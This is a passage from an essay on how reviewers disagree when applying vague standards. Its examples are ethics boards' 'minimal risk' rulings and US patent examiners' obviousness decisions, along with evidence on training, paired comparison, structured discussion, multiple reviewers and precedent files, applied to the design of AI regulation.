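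Ten of the 13 also agreed that the risk of a data breach in such a study was no greater than in ordinary digital life, given how often breaches are in the news. This reasoning follows the definition, but it means that each large breach, by making ordinary life riskier, raises the level of risk that researchers can impose and still call minimal. An AI standard that compared a system's risks with those people already face would likewise allow more risk if AI products in general became more dangerous.

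### The same study before many boards

When a study recruits patients at many hospitals, each hospital's board may review it, so researchers can compare the boards' judgments of the same study. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (Kästner, Behre and colleagues, 2015) describes a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that went to 31 American boards. Seven considered it minimal risk and allowed expedited review, while 24 held a full review. An abstract on Stanford Health Care's website reports a similar split among six medical schools' boards over a study of students' quality of life.

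The largest of these comparisons is *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), by Green and colleagues. They wanted to observe how 43 medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs followed guidelines on diabetes and high blood pressure. One board exempted the study from review and another rejected it as too risky.

| Study | Boards | Expedited review | Full review | Other | Chance that two boards match |
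|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cystic fibrosis genetics | 31 | 7 | 24 | None | 64% |
| Students' quality of life | 6 | 4 | 2 | None | 47% |
| Diabetes and blood pressure care | 43 | 10 | 31 | 1 exempted, 1 rejected | 56% |

All 43 centres in Green's study belonged to one federal department, so differences in law probably explain little of the variation. Habit may explain more, since a board can send a minimal-risk study to the full committee out of caution or routine. It is impossible to tell from the figures how much of the variation comes from such customs and how much from real disagreement about risk.

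Boards in two European studies seem to have agreed far better. Kästner and colleagues sent the protocol for a screening study of children to 19 boards and the protocol for a trial of a stroke treatment to 16. Nearly all the boards were German. None objected to either study, although they took from less than a day to more than four months. In Ireland, 48 boards reviewed a long-running study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024, *IRB challenges in multisite studies*). None of the boards required a change to the protocol, though six took between 21 and 47 weeks.

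This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the boards did not decide independently. The German researchers obtained approval from a lead board before approaching the others, and in each study two boards accepted an earlier decision without reviewing the protocol themselves. The Irish boards received the host university's approval, and most had approved earlier rounds of the same study. An earlier answer can produce agreement by itself, as with the startup reviewers who saw a language model's label before choosing their own. The studies also appear to have been sound, and the boards might still disagree about a doubtful one.

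Of the 65 changes to consent documents that Kästner and colleagues found boards had requested, 23 concerned readability or grammar and only two concerned the risks of the intervention. American boards also focus on consent forms. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes an observational study of 104 reviews by 20 panels, in which the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. In half the reviews, the panel did not compare risks with benefits. Two boards can therefore both approve a study without either having applied the standard that is supposed to determine approval.

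Angell and colleagues came much closer to a noise audit in 2006. In one English region, three ethics committees independently reviewed each of 18 applications. They reached consistent decisions on 11, and kappa was about 0.29. With so few applications, the true kappa could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. The committees judged whole applications rather than a single risk standard, but they had real files and met as they normally would. The low kappa therefore suggests that Shah's chairs did not disagree merely because they were answering alone.

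Reviews of the field have found many studies of how boards vary but very little on whether they decide well. Eder (2023), in *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, describes Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review of 43 studies of American boards. The review found that boards interpreted federal guidance differently, but it found no evidence on the quality of their reviews or on how well they protected participants. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, gathered 198 studies from around the world. Three-quarters examined administrative processes, and none was a controlled trial of a review procedure. Eder concluded that data on the quality and effectiveness of boards' reviews were still missing.

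### Boards that agree with themselves

The variation may arise partly because boards learn from their own past decisions and rarely from each other's. The sociologist Laura Stark observed board meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) and found that members relied on what she called local precedents. When they reviewed a new protocol, they recalled how they had handled a similar one and did the same. This saves time and treats researchers at one institution alike, but another institution's board may have made a different first decision and will keep following it.

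An example shows how large the effect can be. Two boards each classify 100 studies, 25 of each of four types, and have the following precedents:

| Type of study | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Blood draws | Minimal | Minimal |
| MRI scans | Minimal | More than minimal |
| Allergy tests | More than minimal | More than minimal |
| Sensitive surveys | More than minimal | Minimal |

Each board follows its own precedent 95% of the time. If a board judged the same study twice without remembering its first answer, the two answers would match whenever it followed the precedent both times or departed from it both times:

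$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

The boards also agree with each other 90.5% of the time on blood draws and allergy tests. On MRI scans and surveys, where their precedents conflict, they agree 9.5% of the time. Across all 100 studies, their agreement averages 50%. Each board calls half the studies minimal risk, so chance agreement is also 50%. Kappa is therefore 0.81 within each board and zero between them.

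Neither board would notice the disagreement. Each would find its own judgments very consistent if it checked them, and comparing the boards' overall figures would not reveal the disagreement because they are equally strict. The boards have only a pattern difference, meaning that they differ in which studies they judge more strictly.

Precedent can make disagreement between boards persist even if it didn't cause it. The chairs in Shah's study split almost evenly on whether an MRI scan is minimal risk. If boards split the same way and decided each MRI study afresh, two boards would disagree about half the time, and one board would contradict itself just as often. If every board instead follows its first decision, boards stop contradicting themselves. Two boards picked at random still have an even chance of disagreeing, but if they disagree about one MRI study, they will disagree about all of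 them. A researcher who knows the boards' records can then predict which one will be lenient.

Real boards may be less consistent than this. *Informed consent for MRI and fMRI research* (Palmour, Affleck and colleagues, 2011) examined how 43 consent forms approved by Canadian boards dealt with possible abnormalities found on a brain scan. Of the six research sites that supplied at least four forms, five had approved more than one approach. At one site, one study let participants choose whether they and their doctor would be told about the finding, while another required that the doctor be told. Researchers write these forms, and the studies differed, so some of the variation may have been justified. The forms also concern disclosure, not the level of risk. Still, a board that followed precedent closely would probably have approved fewer approaches.

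Poor records may be one reason. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, observes that worries about privacy and legal liability have led boards to keep minimal minutes, so a precedent may survive only in members' memories. Rosenfeld proposes that boards monitor whether they treat similar studies alike and explain any inconsistency. But he warns that "inappropriately consistent decisions are as troubling as arbitrarily inconsistent decisions". In the example above, if there is a right answer, at least one of the boards is wrong about typical MRI studies, and by being consistent it repeats the mistake for every such study.

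### One board for every site

The United States has dealt with conflicting decisions largely by having fewer boards review each study. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) argued for a central board for cancer trials, citing a government finding that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, began requiring a single board for the multi-site studies it funds. Federal regulations now require a single board for most multi-site trials, according to Rosenfeld. The other institutions sign reliance agreements to accept the chosen board's review in place of their own.

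With a single board, a study gets one decision, and researchers avoid the months of correspondence that McCausland and colleagues describe. The European evidence also suggests that later boards add little by repeating the review. In Kästner's two studies, the lead boards asked for 19 and 15 changes. No later board asked for more than ten, and the protocol changes that later boards suggested led to no amendments.

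None of this makes the remaining decision more likely to be right. If a dangerous study is planned for 20 hospitals and each hospital's board independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, two hospitals on average will run the study, and the refusals at the other 18 may alert them. A single board with the same error rate has a 10% chance of approving the study at all 20. The average number of hospitals running the study is the same, but no refusal elsewhere exposes a single board's mistake. Anthropic lost the same kind of warning when it came to rely mainly on one officer's judgment of a capability threshold.

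A distant board may also lack local knowledge. Eder notes that some variation between boards could legitimately reflect such knowledge, for example of a community's history with researchers. Who chooses the board also matters. Rosenfeld describes how commercial boards have long competed for companies' business on speed, responsiveness and ease of submission. If researchers can choose among boards with different precedents, they have a reason to pick a lenient one. Disagreement between boards will then affect which studies go ahead without ever appearing as a conflict.

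Regulators could keep the single decision and still measure its reliability. They could send a random 5% of multi-site studies to a second board, which would review the file without seeing the first board's answer. Researchers would follow only the first board's decision, so the second review need not delay them. Regulators could then see whether boards disagree about "minimal risk" as often as Shah's chairs did.

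## Patent examiners deciding what is "obvious"

Patent offices apply a vague standard far more often than research ethics boards do, but two examiners almost never decide the same application. Researchers therefore have to infer disagreement from how an office assigns applications and how often each examiner grants them. A regulator that sent each AI system to a single reviewer would also have to infer disagreement indirectly.

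An invention has to be new and not obvious to qualify for a patent. US examiners judge whether it would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, given what people already knew (the "prior art"). Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, explain why judging obviousness is harder than checking novelty. To reject an invention as not new, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers all of it. To reject it as obvious, the examiner usually starts with a document that covers part of it, adds other documents or general knowledge, and judges whether a skilled person would have combined them.

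Suppose someone applies to patent a bicycle lock that texts its owner when a thief cuts it. One earlier document describes a lock with a siren, and another describes a car alarm that sends texts. One examiner thinks any competent engineer would have combined the two. Another thinks the engineer would have dismissed the idea because a lock has no room for a large battery. The examiners have the same documents, but they imagine different engineers, much as jurors imagine different reasonable people.

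An examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, spread over several years. The law presumes that the application qualifies, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it must grant the patent. In Frakes and Wasserman's sample, 72% of applications received at least one rejection for obviousness, but 68% ended in a patent, because applicants can narrow their claims and try again. An examiner's grant rate is only a rough measure of how they apply the obviousness test, since it also reflects other grounds for rejection, negotiation, and applicants who give up for business reasons.

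### What grant rates can reveal

Suppose two examiners receive comparable applications, and one grants 80% while the other grants 50%. If both had decided the same 100 applications, they could have agreed on as few as 30 or as many as 70.

| Out of 100 applications | Least disagreement | Unrelated decisions | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grant | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Only the lenient examiner grants | 30 | 40 | 50 |
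| Only the strict examiner grants | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Neither grants | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| They disagree on | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |

They must disagree on at least 30 applications, because the lenient examiner grants 30 more. They can disagree on at most 70, which happens if the strict examiner grants all 20 that the lenient one refuses. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, gives the general rule for judges. If two judges decide in favour of a claimant at rates *p* and *q*, the share of cases on which they disagree, *d*, lies within these limits:

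$$|p-q| \le d \le \min(p+q,\ 2-p-q)$$

More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. Even if a million applications gave exactly 80% and 50% for the two rates, every column of the table would still fit them. We also can't tell from the rates whether the examiners agree more often than they would by chance.

The 30-point gap in grant rates is a level difference, and any disagreement above 30% comes from pattern differences. Grant rates do not reveal pattern differences, since two examiners who each grant 50% of applications could agree on all of them or none. If the gap stays at 30 points, each application that only the strict examiner would grant adds two disagreements, because the lenient examiner must grant one more that the strict examiner would refuse.

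Many researchers fill this gap by assuming that decision-makers differ only in strictness, so that a lenient one grants everything a strict one would. *Judicial Errors*, by the economist Samuel Norris, tested that assumption on Canadian refugee appeals, which go through more than one stage. If two judges let through the same share of appeals at the first stage, but one judge's appeals succeed more often at the next, the judges must have chosen different appeals. Norris rejected the assumption and found disagreement on at least 17% of appeals, where the existing method gave roughly 7%. For comparison, two judges who approved appeals at random at the average rate of 14% would disagree on about 24%.

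### How much examiners differ

*Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) describes an early study by Cockburn, Kortum and Stern of 182 patents whose validity a federal appeals court had decided. The study found that courts were more likely to uphold patents from some examiners than from others, and concluded that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners". But people only litigate unusual patents, and the sample did not include applications that examiners had refused.

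*Patent Trial and Appeal Board's Consistency-Enhancing Function* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) has the best figures on how much grant rates vary between examiners, based on about four million decisions by more than 15,000 examiners. The average examiner granted 67% of applications, and the standard deviation between examiners was about 20 percentage points. If grant rates are roughly normally distributed, the rates of two randomly chosen examiners would differ by about 23 points on average. If examiners also receive comparable applications, two of them judging the same applications would disagree on at least 23% on average, and at most 66%.

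That minimum is probably too high, because some of these examiners work in different technologies and never see comparable applications. When Frakes and Wasserman adjusted for technology, year, pay grade and experience, the spread shrank somewhat but was still far larger than chance would produce.

Lemley and Sampat asked which examiners are lenient. They followed 9,846 applications filed in January 2001 until each was granted or abandoned, and compared examiners within the same technology team.

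| Examiner's experience | Applications granted | Patents granted without any rejection | Earlier patents the examiner cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 66% | 11% | 6.6 |
| 2–4 years | 72% | 17% | 6.2 |
| 5–7 years | 77% | 22% | 5.6 |
| 8 years or more | 78% | 24% | 4.8 |

Senior examiners cited less prior art and more often granted an application exactly as filed, without negotiating narrower claims. Lemley and Sampat therefore think these examiners were doing less work on each application, and doubt that experience had made them quicker to see what deserves a patent. But citations are an imperfect measure of searching, and the study can't show whether junior or senior examiners were closer to the correct grant rate.

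### The same inventions in Europe

Some applicants in Lemley and Sampat's data also sought a patent for the same invention at the European Patent Office. Both offices had decided 2,140 of these applications by June 2008.

| | Granted in Europe | Not granted in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Granted in the US | 1,143 | 525 |
| Not granted in the US | 128 | 344 |

The US office granted 78% of the inventions and the European office 59%. The table shows that they disagreed on 31%, with a kappa of 0.32. The grant rates alone would have been consistent with disagreement on anywhere from 19% to 63%. The gap between those rates accounts for 19 points of the disagreement, and the other 12 arise because the European office granted 128 inventions that the US office did not.

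The two offices apply different laws, so the 31% doesn't measure disagreement between two American examiners. Some applicants presumably also dropped their applications at one office for commercial reasons. But the table shows how much disagreement a comparison of rates can miss, even when one office is clearly stricter.

Comparison with European decisions suggests that experienced American examiners were more lenient mainly on doubtful inventions. When the European office had granted a patent, senior and junior American examiners were about equally likely to grant one too. When it had rejected the application, examiners with at least eight years' experience were 12 percentage points more likely than beginners to grant a patent. Lemley and Sampat are reluctant, however, to treat the European decisions as correct.

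### Less time, more patents

Examiners at the US office are promoted as they gain experience, and promotion reduces the time they get for each application. Frakes and Wasserman used this to study the effect of time pressure. For a patent application in artificial intelligence, an examiner got 45.1 hours at the junior grade GS-7 and 23.4 at the senior grade GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the time fell from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

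Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. As the time allotted per application roughly halved, grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. Examiners also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write. They estimate that the office would grant nearly 20% fewer patents if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner.

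Grant rates rose even after early promotions, which did not change supervision, so the lighter supervision of senior examiners is unlikely to explain the whole increase. When Frakes and Wasserman controlled for grade, an examiner with 14 or more years' service was about as likely to grant a patent as the same examiner in the first two years. Much of what Lemley and Sampat attributed to experience may therefore have been due to shorter deadlines.

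The extra patents also seem to be worse on average. After an examiner's promotion, owners generally renewed that examiner's patents less often, and later patents cited them less. But renewals and citations are evidence of commercial and technical value, and an invention with little value can still be non-obvious.

Two reviewers could therefore apply the same standard differently because one has half as long to look for problems. Rewriting the definition of "obvious" would do little to change that. The effect depends on which decision is the default. An AI regulator that had to approve any system it found no problems with would probably approve more systems when its staff were rushed, while one that required the company to prove safety might approve fewer.

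### Examiners who specialise

Examiners' grant rates are comparable only if the examiners receive similar applications. Lemley and Sampat interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors, and most of the supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. This method isn't strictly random, but it keeps anyone from sending weak applications to a particular examiner.

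Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, used 2.7 million applications to test whether those in each narrow technology category were spread randomly across a team's examiners. If assignment were random, about 1% of the tests would have rejected randomness, but 27% did. The rate was 59% in chemicals and materials and only 2% in computer architecture, software and security. The low figure for software may partly reflect cruder categories, which would hide some specialisation.

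A specialist may therefore look strict only because of the applications in that specialty. In the earlier example, suppose the examiner who grants 50% works on a crowded technology where any examiner's grant rate would be 10 points lower. The gap on identical applications would then be 20 points, so it would be wrong to conclude that the two examiners must disagree on at least 30% of them. Specialisation can also hide a gap if the lenient examiner receives the weaker applications.

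Righi and Simcoe found that more specialised examiners grant modestly fewer patents (about 3 points fewer for a typical difference in specialisation). They suggest that specialists find relevant prior art more easily. If so, grant rates differ partly because examiners would treat the same application differently, and perhaps partly because they receive different applications.

This objection weakens the findings on time pressure least, because Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades. An examiner's mix of work could still change with promotion, but when they controlled for technology and other features of the application, grant rates still rose by 14 percentage points from GS-7 to GS-14, compared with 19 without those controls. Lemley and Sampat's result on experience also holds up fairly well. Among applications with the same outcome in Europe, the most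 experienced examiners were still 7 percentage points more likely to grant a patent than beginners.

The overall spread of 20 points is a less certain measure of disagreement. Frakes and Wasserman defended it in 2019 by citing an earlier draft by Righi and Simcoe, which had found no sign that particular examiners received the more important or broader applications. The 2018 version of that paper found that neither was randomly distributed, though differences in technology explained most of the pattern. Some of the spread must therefore come from the applications, but only very large hidden differences within teams could explain all of it.

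Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, who used examiners' leniency to study the effects of patents, replied to the objection on the patent law blog Written Description. They argued that assignment need not be strictly random, as long as it is unrelated to the outcome under study, and that researchers should test this in every sample. This defence of the method is reasonable, but it means a result from software patents may not carry over to chemistry.

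In October 2020 the US office replaced its old system for assigning applications. Software now uses an application's technology codes to find the "best available examiner", according to the USPTO's examining manual (2022). The blog warned in 2022 that assignments made after the change were unlikely to be as good as random. Better matching may well improve decisions, but it also ends the near-random assignment that had revealed how much examiners differed. A year after the change, the office was sponsoring a student project, *Measuring Patent Examination Consistency at the United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2021), to find other ways of measuring consistency.

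### Checks that work in one direction

In March 2000 the US patent office began requiring a second examiner to review any decision to grant a business method patent, which covers a way of doing business such as taking orders online. Critics had complained that many of these inventions were obvious. The share of these applications that were granted fell steeply over the next few years. The office also required broader searches and trained its examiners, so the second review may explain only part of the fall.

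A lower grant rate shows that the office became stricter. Whether it became more consistent depends on how lenient examiners were to begin with. Suppose every examiner has the same chance of granting a borderline application, and the second examiner decides independently of the first. If the office could process the same application twice with different staff, the two results would conflict this often:

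| Chance that an examiner grants a borderline application | Conflicting results, one examiner | Conflicting results, with second check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 30% | 42% | 16% |

In the top row, 80% of borderline applications used to succeed. With the second check only 64% do (0.8 × 0.8), so the outcome depends more on who reviews the application. The check makes results more consistent only if the chance of a grant was below about 62% before it was added. Critics thought examiners were too lenient, and if they were right, the office may have become both stricter and less consistent. Second examiners probably deferred to the first in some cases, which would weaken the check's effect on consistency in either direction.

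Even if conflicting results fell, examiners might not have come to agree on what "obvious" meant. Two examiners who each grant 10% of applications can disagree on at most 20%, even if they grant entirely different ones. To learn whether examiners agreed on which inventions were obvious, the office would have had to send some refusals to a second examiner as well, and record both decisions. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its February survey had the same limitation.

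Appeals mostly push examiners toward granting patents. In the 2017 financial year, the US patent office's appeal board decided more than 14,000 appeals against refusals but only about 1,500 challenges to granted patents. Frakes and Wasserman found that an examiner's grant rate rose by about 2 percentage points after the board first overturned one of the examiner's refusals. After a first challenge to a patent the examiner had granted, the rate fell by about half a point within two years, too little to distinguish from no change, and by about 1.5 points after three years.

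Strict examiners have more refusals overturned, so appeals bring them closer to the average, but 2 points is small compared with a standard deviation of 20. Lenient examiners also get less feedback, since they take no part in proceedings over granted patents and the board doesn't send them the result. An AI regulator should expect a similar imbalance, because a company whose system is rejected has a strong reason to appeal, while the people whom a wrongly approved system might harm may never hear of the decision.

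### Using the method on AI systems

An AI regulator could collect better data than the patent office did if it planned to do so from the start. It would group similar files, such as claims that a hiring tool poses no "significant risk of harm", and randomly assign each one to a qualified reviewer. It would record the reviewer's first decision before the company could revise its file, because later negotiation makes it harder to tell what the reviewer thought of the original. The gap between two reviewers' approval rates would then give the minimum share of files on which they would disagree.

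The regulator would need many files to measure how much its reviewers differ. If two reviewers decide 100 files each and approve 80% and 50%, the margin of error on the 30-point gap is about 13 points either way. If reviewers with identical standards and a true approval rate of 67% decided only 25 files each, their approval rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 points. National authorities checking hiring or credit software might eventually have enough files, but a regulator of frontier models would not, because there are only a handful of developers.

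To detect pattern differences, the regulator would also need a small noise audit. If two reviewers disagreed on 40% of 200 shared files, the margin of error would be about 7 points. That is much more precise than an estimate from approval rates alone, since reviewers who approve 80% and 50% of files could disagree on anywhere from 30% to 70% of them. The regulator could still send most medical chatbots to its medical specialists, as the patent office now sends applications to specialist examiners, and assign only a random tenth by lot among all competent reviewers.

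## Training, worked examples, discussion and precedent files

A regulator whose reviewers disagree on 40% of shared files can train them, rewrite its guidance, have them discuss cases or assign several reviewers to each file. All of these can raise agreement. Testing whether they also make decisions more accurate is harder, because it requires cases with known answers, and a vague standard has few. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparable tasks, such as grading medical trials or moderating comments.

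### Practising on cases with agreed scores

In frame-of-reference training, a trainer explains what each score means and gives examples. Reviewers score a practice case separately and compare answers before the trainer reveals the agreed score and the reasons for it. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many experiments and found that the training makes ratings more accurate, although the gain depends on how researchers measure accuracy.

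Medical researchers make a judgment fairly similar to "significant risk" when they rate whether a flaw in a clinical trial creates a low, unclear or high risk of bias. *Effect of standardized training* (da Costa, Beckett and colleagues, 2017) tested training on this task by randomly assigning four inexperienced doctoral students to two pairs. All four heard an hour's lecture. One pair also received detailed instructions and scored ten practice articles, discussing their answers with an expert after the fifth and the tenth. The whole course took about eight hours. Each student then rated 56 trials, and two experts rated the same trials as a reference.

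| Kappa, range across questions | Lecture only | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Between the pair's joint answers and the experts' | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The full training made the two students' ratings nearly identical but brought them only partly into line with the experts'. One question was whether the people who measured patients' results knew which treatment each patient had received. The students agreed perfectly with each other on it, but their kappa with the experts was 0.41, their lowest on any question. Checking only whether the students agreed with each other would have missed this disagreement with the experts.

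Training probably improved accuracy too. The fully trained pair was closer to the experts on every question, though the difference was clearly larger than chance on only two. But the experts used the same written instructions, and one of them had trained the students, so part of the gain may come from the students learning that expert's reading of the tool. Each condition also had only one pair, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from differences between the pairs.

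A much shorter form of training is an 11-minute video that Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, made for people who score research proposals. They randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch it or not, then asked them to match four short descriptions, such as "strong but has numerous minor weaknesses", to scores on the official nine-point scale. Those who watched the video chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, and the video raised the ICC from 0.61 to 0.89. Professors who had served on review panels (19 on average) thought they knew the scale better than novices did, but were no more accurate.

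Participants in this experiment read descriptions instead of full proposals. The descriptions already indicated whether a weakness was minor or moderate, which is the hard part of a reviewer's job to decide. Sattler and colleagues say their result is probably a best case, since studies of full proposals tend to find ICCs between 0.2 and 0.4. An 11-minute video like this is worthwhile if reviewers are misusing a scale, but it won't help them judge the proposals they are scoring.

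Training seems to help mostly through practice. *Rater training* tested the components of a training programme separately and found that the explanatory content made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than a control group. Practice ratings improved accuracy, especially with feedback. More training isn't always better. The review *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial with 44 surgeons in which those who took a long course matched an expert consensus 88% of the time and those who took a short one 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

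Before training reviewers, an AI regulator would need practice cases with agreed scores. It could take some from court rulings or the European Commission's worked examples, but for most capability thresholds the only available "correct" answer is the AI company's own. Training on that answer would make the company's reviewers agree more often, but they would also repeat any mistake in it.

### Anchors and smaller questions

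An anchored scale puts an example beside each level, so a reviewer can ask whether a new system is riskier than the example at level 3. But a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers. Those raters might have needed to see and discuss examples of each level.

Reviewers can also compare two cases directly instead of scoring each one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the artistic quality of images both ways. In at least 14 of 15 groups of judgments, they agreed more when comparing pairs. The gain was largest for overall quality and conception, where the rubric was most ambiguous, and smallest for colour.

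Comparing pairs removes the effect of differences in strictness, because a strict reviewer and a lenient one can still agree on which chatbot is riskier. It doesn't establish whether either chatbot poses a "significant" risk. To establish that, the regulator would have to include a few reference systems that it has already placed just above or just below the threshold. Reviewers would then agree more about new systems, but they would be right only if the regulator had placed the reference systems correctly.

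Splitting a broad judgment into parts can improve accuracy as well as agreement, at least for language models. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that models checking the work of AI research agents caught errors more accurately when they judged it in small pieces than all at once. Adding an explicit rubric had mixed effects and sometimes confused models that struggled with long texts.

The 20-question decision tree for the EU AI Act similarly seemed to lower agreement on difficult cases. Splitting a judgment into smaller questions probably helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. For example, two reviewers are likely to agree on how often a chatbot gave a dangerous dose in testing, but they may not agree on whether its advice "materially" influenced a patient. Asking that as a separate question leaves "materially" just as vague.

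### Answering before talking

Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also spread the opinion of whoever speaks first. Delphi studies reduce this risk by collecting private answers before people see what the others think. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation between two rounds of private answers. Each expert researches the question alone and gives a lower limit, an upper limit, a best estimate and a level of confidence. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers, and the experts discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each expert then privately gives a second answer, and the facilitator averages the second answers.

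*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. In the first round, the typical group average had about a quarter less error than the typical individual. After the discussion, the typical group's error fell by a further 13%, and six of the eight groups improved. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate.

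Some of the largest improvements came from people who had misunderstood a question. Comparing answers may help with vague standards for the same reason, because reviewers who read "reasonable" differently may not otherwise notice. Hemming and colleagues also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so a regulator can't count on getting the same benefit by giving every file to its most senior reviewer.

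The researchers could check accuracy because someone later measured the reef. Nobody will measure whether a risk was "significant", so their evidence supports using the protocol for the factual parts of a safety judgment, such as how often a hiring tool will reject qualified people. Discussing whether that rate is acceptable might improve people's reasoning or merely make them conform. The method also takes time and patience. The researchers invited 305 people, 76 took part, and 18 of those dropped out before the second round.

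Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein propose the mediating assessments protocol, a related method for decisions with several parts. The organisation lists a few separate questions in advance. Reviewers answer each one independently, preferably by comparing the case with similar cases. The group then discusses the questions one at a time, with private votes before and after each discussion. Nobody gives an overall verdict until the end, so an early impression that a company is careless is less likely to affect every answer. The evidence for the protocol comes largely from research on structured job interviews, and there seems to be no controlled test of the full protocol on a safety standard.

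### Several reviewers for one file

Averaging several independent ratings makes the result more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one reviewer's ratings have a reliability of ICC<sub>1</sub>, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of:

$$ICC_k = \frac{k \times ICC_1}{1 + (k-1) \times ICC_1}$$

If the ICC for one reviewer is 0.30, the ICC for the average of three reviewers is 0.90 / 1.60, or 0.56. This figure describes how well that average would match the average of another three reviewers. Each extra reviewer raises the ICC by less than the one before.

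| Reviewers per file | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Averaging reviewers' scores reduces their independent errors but not any error they share. Suppose reviewers score a system's risk out of 100, and each typically errs by 15 points in a random direction. They also all score 10 points too low because their training left out one kind of harm. The typical total error is 18 points for one reviewer, 13 for the average of three and 11 for the average of ten, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 10.

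Majority voting can reduce accuracy when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But on a confusing kind of case, where each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35% of the time. Extra moderators would not have helped with the Knin cartoon, which moderators had cleared about 40 times in a row.

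Some disagreement can be corrected without adding reviewers. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) points out that consistent differences in severity between judges are structured variation that researchers can model. If a regulator knows that one reviewer scores eight points higher than the rest on shared files, it can subtract eight points from that reviewer's scores. It can't correct pattern differences, where reviewers rank the files differently, with a single adjustment. Averaging several reviewers' scores is most useful for those differences.

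A regulator that needs only a yes or no from three reviewers can send each file to two of them and call in the third only if they disagree. This gives the same majority verdict for less money. If pairs agree on 80% of files, each file needs 2.2 reviewers on average instead of three. The third vote is independent only if that reviewer hasn't seen the first two answers.

Other forms of adjudication are weaker than they look. In the experiment by da Costa and colleagues, students discussed every disagreement until each pair had a joint answer, which was then compared with the experts' answer. The pair who had only heard the lecture reached a kappa of 0.10 with the experts on how trials handled missing results, even after discussion. Each pair agreed perfectly by the end because it had to settle on one answer. Regulators should therefore keep the original ratings, and adjudicate a sample of agreed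 cases too, so that they don't repeat Anthropic's mistake of questioning only the minority.

### What goes in a precedent file

Training fades and staff leave, but a written decision can guide reviewers who never met the people who made it. A precedent file is only useful, though, if each entry gives a later reviewer enough information to tell whether a new case is really similar. An entry for the medicines chatbot discussed earlier might look like this:

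| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | Answers the public's questions about medicines. Gave dangerous advice about doses in 3 of 10,000 test conversations. No pharmacist checks the answers. |
| Standard | "Reasonable" safeguards, second version of the guidance |
| Decision | Not reasonable |
| Reasons | A cheap filter would have caught most of the dangerous doses, and patients can't spot a wrong dose themselves. |
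| Dissent | One reviewer of three thought the rate acceptable because other public sources of advice are no safer. |
| Status | In force. A pharmacist's check could change the result. |

The reasons matter most when the next case differs slightly. If a new chatbot had the same error rate but no cheap filter existed, a reviewer who knew only the verdict would reject it, while one who had read the reasons would see that the main argument didn't apply. Recording the dissent in the file keeps a 2–1 decision from looking as certain as a unanimous one.

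Reviewers also have to find the right entries. Lawyers use indexes and keywords that specialists maintain. A new file has no such index, so Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and retrieved the closest matches. This is quick but can miss important differences. For example, two rota tools with almost identical descriptions could fall into different classes under the EU AI Act because one of them profiles workers. Reviewers should therefore be able to search by such facts too. Two reviewers using the same file also need to see the same entries, or they may disagree only because their searches returned different results.

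Some decisions will turn out to be wrong or out of date, and without a way to overrule them, a precedent file would preserve mistakes, as ethics boards' local precedents can. A senior panel could overrule a decision by marking its entry, explaining which reason no longer holds and linking to its replacement. The panel shouldn't delete the entry, because later decisions may depend on it. If reviewers always record which precedents they relied on, the panel can find those later decisions and recheck them. A court ruling, a change in the law or a serious incident should prompt a review.

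### Experiments with precedents

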